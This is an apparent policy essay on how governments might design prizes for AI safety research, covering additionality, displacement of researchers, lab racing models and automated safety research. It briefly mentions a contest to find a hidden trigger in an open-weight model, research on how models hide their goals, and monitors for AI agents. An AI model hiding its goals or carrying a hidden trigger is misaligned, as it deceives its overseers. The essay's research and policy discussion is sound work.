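A programme that can't redirect the largest companies could still pay for useful work elsewhere. The research outsiders can do depends heavily on their access to the leading models, including the weights.

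| Team | What it can do without outside access to frontier models | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Test methods on its own models, including unreleased ones | Show that a method works inside a rival's model |
| Start-up or specialist firm | Build monitors, security tools and hardware, and test them with open models | Retrain a closed model or inspect its internal workings |
| University or non-profit team | Develop theory, proofs and benchmarks, and experiment on open models | Show that a method works on the most capable closed systems |

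Only frontier labs can put a safety method into the most widely used closed models. Governments might achieve more by paying these labs to test and adopt other people's methods than by funding research the labs can already afford. For example, a government could pay a lab $5 million to try the three best outside methods on its newest model and publish the results. This would take some of the lab's staff and compute, but much less than running its own research programme.

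Start-ups and specialist firms are easier to influence with cash than the largest AI companies. A $20 million prize could exceed a small firm's annual budget, and having a government as its first customer might attract investors. These firms can compete without access to frontier models if their product is separate from the model, such as a device that detects tampering with AI chips. A firm selling a monitor for AI agents could develop it with open models, but would need at least ordinary customer access to show that it works on the best models.

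**University and non-profit teams** can do a lot with a small open model if the organisers design the problem for it. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants looked for a hidden trigger in an open-weight model. He also says some people may see a reputational risk in taking money from AI company employees. This concern matters most for researchers who are valued partly for their independence from the companies, and independent judges and clear criteria would reduce it.

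### Would the work have happened anyway?

Delaney warns that prize-winning research may not be additional, meaning that it might have happened without the payment. Large companies are especially likely to do such research anyway, because they already lose money when their systems behave unsafely.

Suppose a €40 million prize raises the chance that someone reaches a milestone by 2029 from 30% to 50%. The government pays €20 million on average, but the prize adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so each additional success costs €100 million. If the chance without a prize were 45%, each additional success would cost €400 million. A prize that only speeds up success should be judged by the value of the time saved.

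Choosing milestones by lottery would be the best way to measure how much extra work the prizes produce. The government could write 20 milestones of similar difficulty, offer prizes for ten chosen at random, and track progress on all 20. It would need to keep the selection date secret until the tests were ready, so that labs couldn't hold back work in the hope of being paid for it.

Twenty milestones would give only a rough answer. If teams reached eight of the ten milestones with prizes and four of the ten without, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 12 even if the prizes had no effect. Measuring how much scores improved would provide more information than only counting passes. The government could also repeat the lottery in later rounds and combine the results.

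A lottery isn't possible for a single large prize. Before announcing the prize, the government could ask forecasters to estimate the chance of success without it. The government could also require entrants to submit dated project plans, budgets and experiment logs from the previous year. Labs could still hide earlier work, but the government could take the money back if their records were false. If an entrant had already scheduled and funded the winning project, the government should credit little of the result to the prize.

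### What people stop doing

A prize can cause new work and still be harmful. Delaney worries that researchers may leave more important problems to work on the prize topic, an effect economists call displacement.

Suppose a team is studying how models hide their goals, and its work is worth €30 million to the public. A prize draws the team away from that work to pursue a factual-accuracy milestone worth €20 million. The team succeeds, and the government reports a €20 million benefit, but the public is €10 million worse off even before counting the cost of the prize. This displacement is most worrying when it affects experienced safety researchers, because there are few of them. A lab might enter a contest by moving its existing safety team to the prize topic.

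Displacement also distorts the lottery test. Suppose teams would have reached half of the 20 milestones without prizes. If prizes moved researchers from the unfunded milestones to the funded ones, success might rise to 70% on the funded ones and fall to 30% on the others. The comparison would show a gain of 40 percentage points, although the total number of successes hadn't changed. To detect this, the government would need an estimate of progress from before the lottery, or a comparison with research areas that the prizes were unlikely to affect.

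The funder could check directly whether the payments displace other work by tracking people and compute. Each entrant would report what its main researchers had worked on in the six months before joining and which projects it had paused. Independent experts could then judge whether the paused projects were more valuable than the new ones. Surveying safety researchers before and after the announcement would identify those who changed topics without entering.

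For large labs, payment could also depend on total safety effort. If a lab put 30 people on a prize project but took all 30 from other safety work, the government would reduce the reward or pay nothing. This would tempt labs to relabel capability research as safety research. Gan notes that outsiders can monitor a lab's compute use more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would need to examine a sample of projects.

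### Could a prize make labs race harder?

Rehse and Valet propose paying the first developer to reach a milestone. Labs already race to release more capable models, so a public reward might make the race worse.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs. The prize in the model is the commercial value of being first to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field, not a government award.

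Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. A lab that uses more arrives sooner and is more likely to win the prize, but it also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's future earnings. The lab gets all the benefit of its head start but counts only a third of the added risk to the industry.

In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the catastrophe hazard by at least

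*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's future value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one-half. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same research share for everybody, nobody could gain a lead, and the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

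Under these assumptions, the racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. This gap is not measured but follows from the scenario's inputs, since Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that the labs would put half their compute into research. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the gap would be smaller, with the common rule cutting the risk to about 4%.

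A public prize would add little to what the winning lab already stands to gain. If the three labs' future value totals $3 trillion and half goes to the winner, adding $1 billion to the winner's prize would raise the hurdle by about 0.0025 percentage points. Raising it by even 0.1 points would take about $40 billion. The $3 trillion figure is conservative, since Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share, valuation above USD 1.4* reported a share price that valued Anthropic alone at more than $1.4 trillion. A cash prize too small to redirect a leading lab is also too small to make it race much harder, though exclusive rights to a large public market could have more effect.

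The model also treats the share of compute that goes to safety as fixed, so it can't show whether a safety prize would increase that share. And a race to develop a safety technique doesn't carry the same danger as a race to develop more capable models. It could help, because in Gan's model safety knowledge gained early makes every later system less dangerous.

### When labs spend safety gains on speed

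Another of Gan's results applies more directly to safety milestones. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and labs don't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But safer technology makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested, this response cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

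Labs may respond to a new safety method by shortening testing or bringing releases forward, so a government should expect a successful prize to reduce risk by less than tests of the winning method suggest. Most of the benefit would remain, so this is not a reason to stop paying for safety research. The government could measure the effect by checking whether labs change their testing times or release dates after adopting a new method.

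I give less weight to another of Gan's calculations, in which every lab must use 25% of its compute for safety. The labs respond by putting the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. They can do this because customer revenue has no value in the model, but real companies could hardly stop serving their customers.

Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. A safety programme should therefore be careful about turning start-ups into new frontier developers, which is the aim of SPRIND's contest. A start-up that sells a safety tool to existing labs doesn't raise this problem.

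### Cheap compute and performance floors

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when a government changes the price of compute. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. Performance improves its chance of winning the market, while safety reduces the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. In their model,

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

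where *p* is performance, *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute used for each. *A* and *B* measure the developer's productivity, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. A higher *θ* means that better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both one-half and *θ* is 2. If cheaper compute leads a developer to double both uses, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to about 2.8 to 1 (74%). If *θ* were one-half, the odds would rise by 19%. Jensen and colleagues find that with identical developers, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

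They also find that a very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win the race while maintaining a high level of safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by bringing a weaker developer closer to the leader. Subsidizing a developer that takes safety more seriously reliably helps only if it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals.

These results apply more to computing credits than to milestone payments. A credit lowers the cost of compute, and a developer can spend the saving on performance. A milestone payment rewards a safety result after the fact and doesn't make additional compute cheaper. The difference is smaller for a start-up short of cash that would spend its winnings on training a larger model. A government that offers credits should therefore restrict them to the safety project and check how entrants use them.

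A payment with a performance floor can also fund capability. With *α* and *β* at one-half and *θ* at 1, a developer that must raise performance by 20% to meet the floor needs 44% more compute for performance. It also needs 44% more compute for safety to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. The government would be paying for a more capable model and for the work of making it as safe as the old one.

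To avoid this, the government could set the floor at the performance of a model already on sale and keep it there for the whole contest. An entrant would then have to show that its safety method doesn't make an existing model less useful, but would gain nothing by building a more powerful one.

Some safety methods also improve capability directly. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably may let customers give it longer and riskier tasks. Public money for such work may speed up the race between AI companies. The risk is smaller with methods that add little to capability, such as a test for hidden goals or a monitor that an outside inspector controls.

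### What should prizes buy if AI can do the research?

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the model failures they targeted. If AI systems can do this cheaply and reliably, that will change which safety goals deserve a prize.

Ten successes out of ten are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. If the failures were a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the method works on more than about 74% of similar failures. It would be much weaker evidence about failures that nobody had identified. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

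Automated research is likely to be most effective on tasks with a clear score, because an AI system can try many approaches and keep the ones that raise the score. Prizes are also easiest to write for these tasks. A government that based its rewards on the cost of human researchers could overpay badly. Suppose a human team needs a €40 million prize to break even because the work costs €20 million and has a 50% chance of success. If an automated system can do the same work for €1 million with an 80% chance of success, a prize of €1.25 million would be enough.

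Leading labs would probably benefit first, since they have early access to their own best models. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's filing. A lab that can fix a known failure cheaply has little reason to wait for a public reward, so as fixes get cheaper, more of the public money would go to work the lab would have done anyway. Universities could lose contests they might otherwise have won unless the organisers gave every team the same AI tools and compute budget.

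For problems with a clear score, the government could pay for fixes that work beyond the examples contestants have seen. Organisers might collect 20 model failures, reveal ten and pay only for improvement on the other ten, so that an automated researcher couldn't earn money by patching just the known examples. The fixes would also have to leave the model equally useful.

Finding serious failures that the labs' own automated researchers miss could become more valuable. A government could pay outside teams for each one they found, and pay more if it appeared in several companies' models. AI systems could help with the search, but people would still have to decide which failures mattered. The government could also pay for independent replication, because a lab's automated researchers and automated judges may miss the same problems.

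If automation makes measurable work cheap, a government could shift much of its prize budget to grants for work that nobody knows how to score. It could keep some prizes for physical devices, which people would still have to build and attack.
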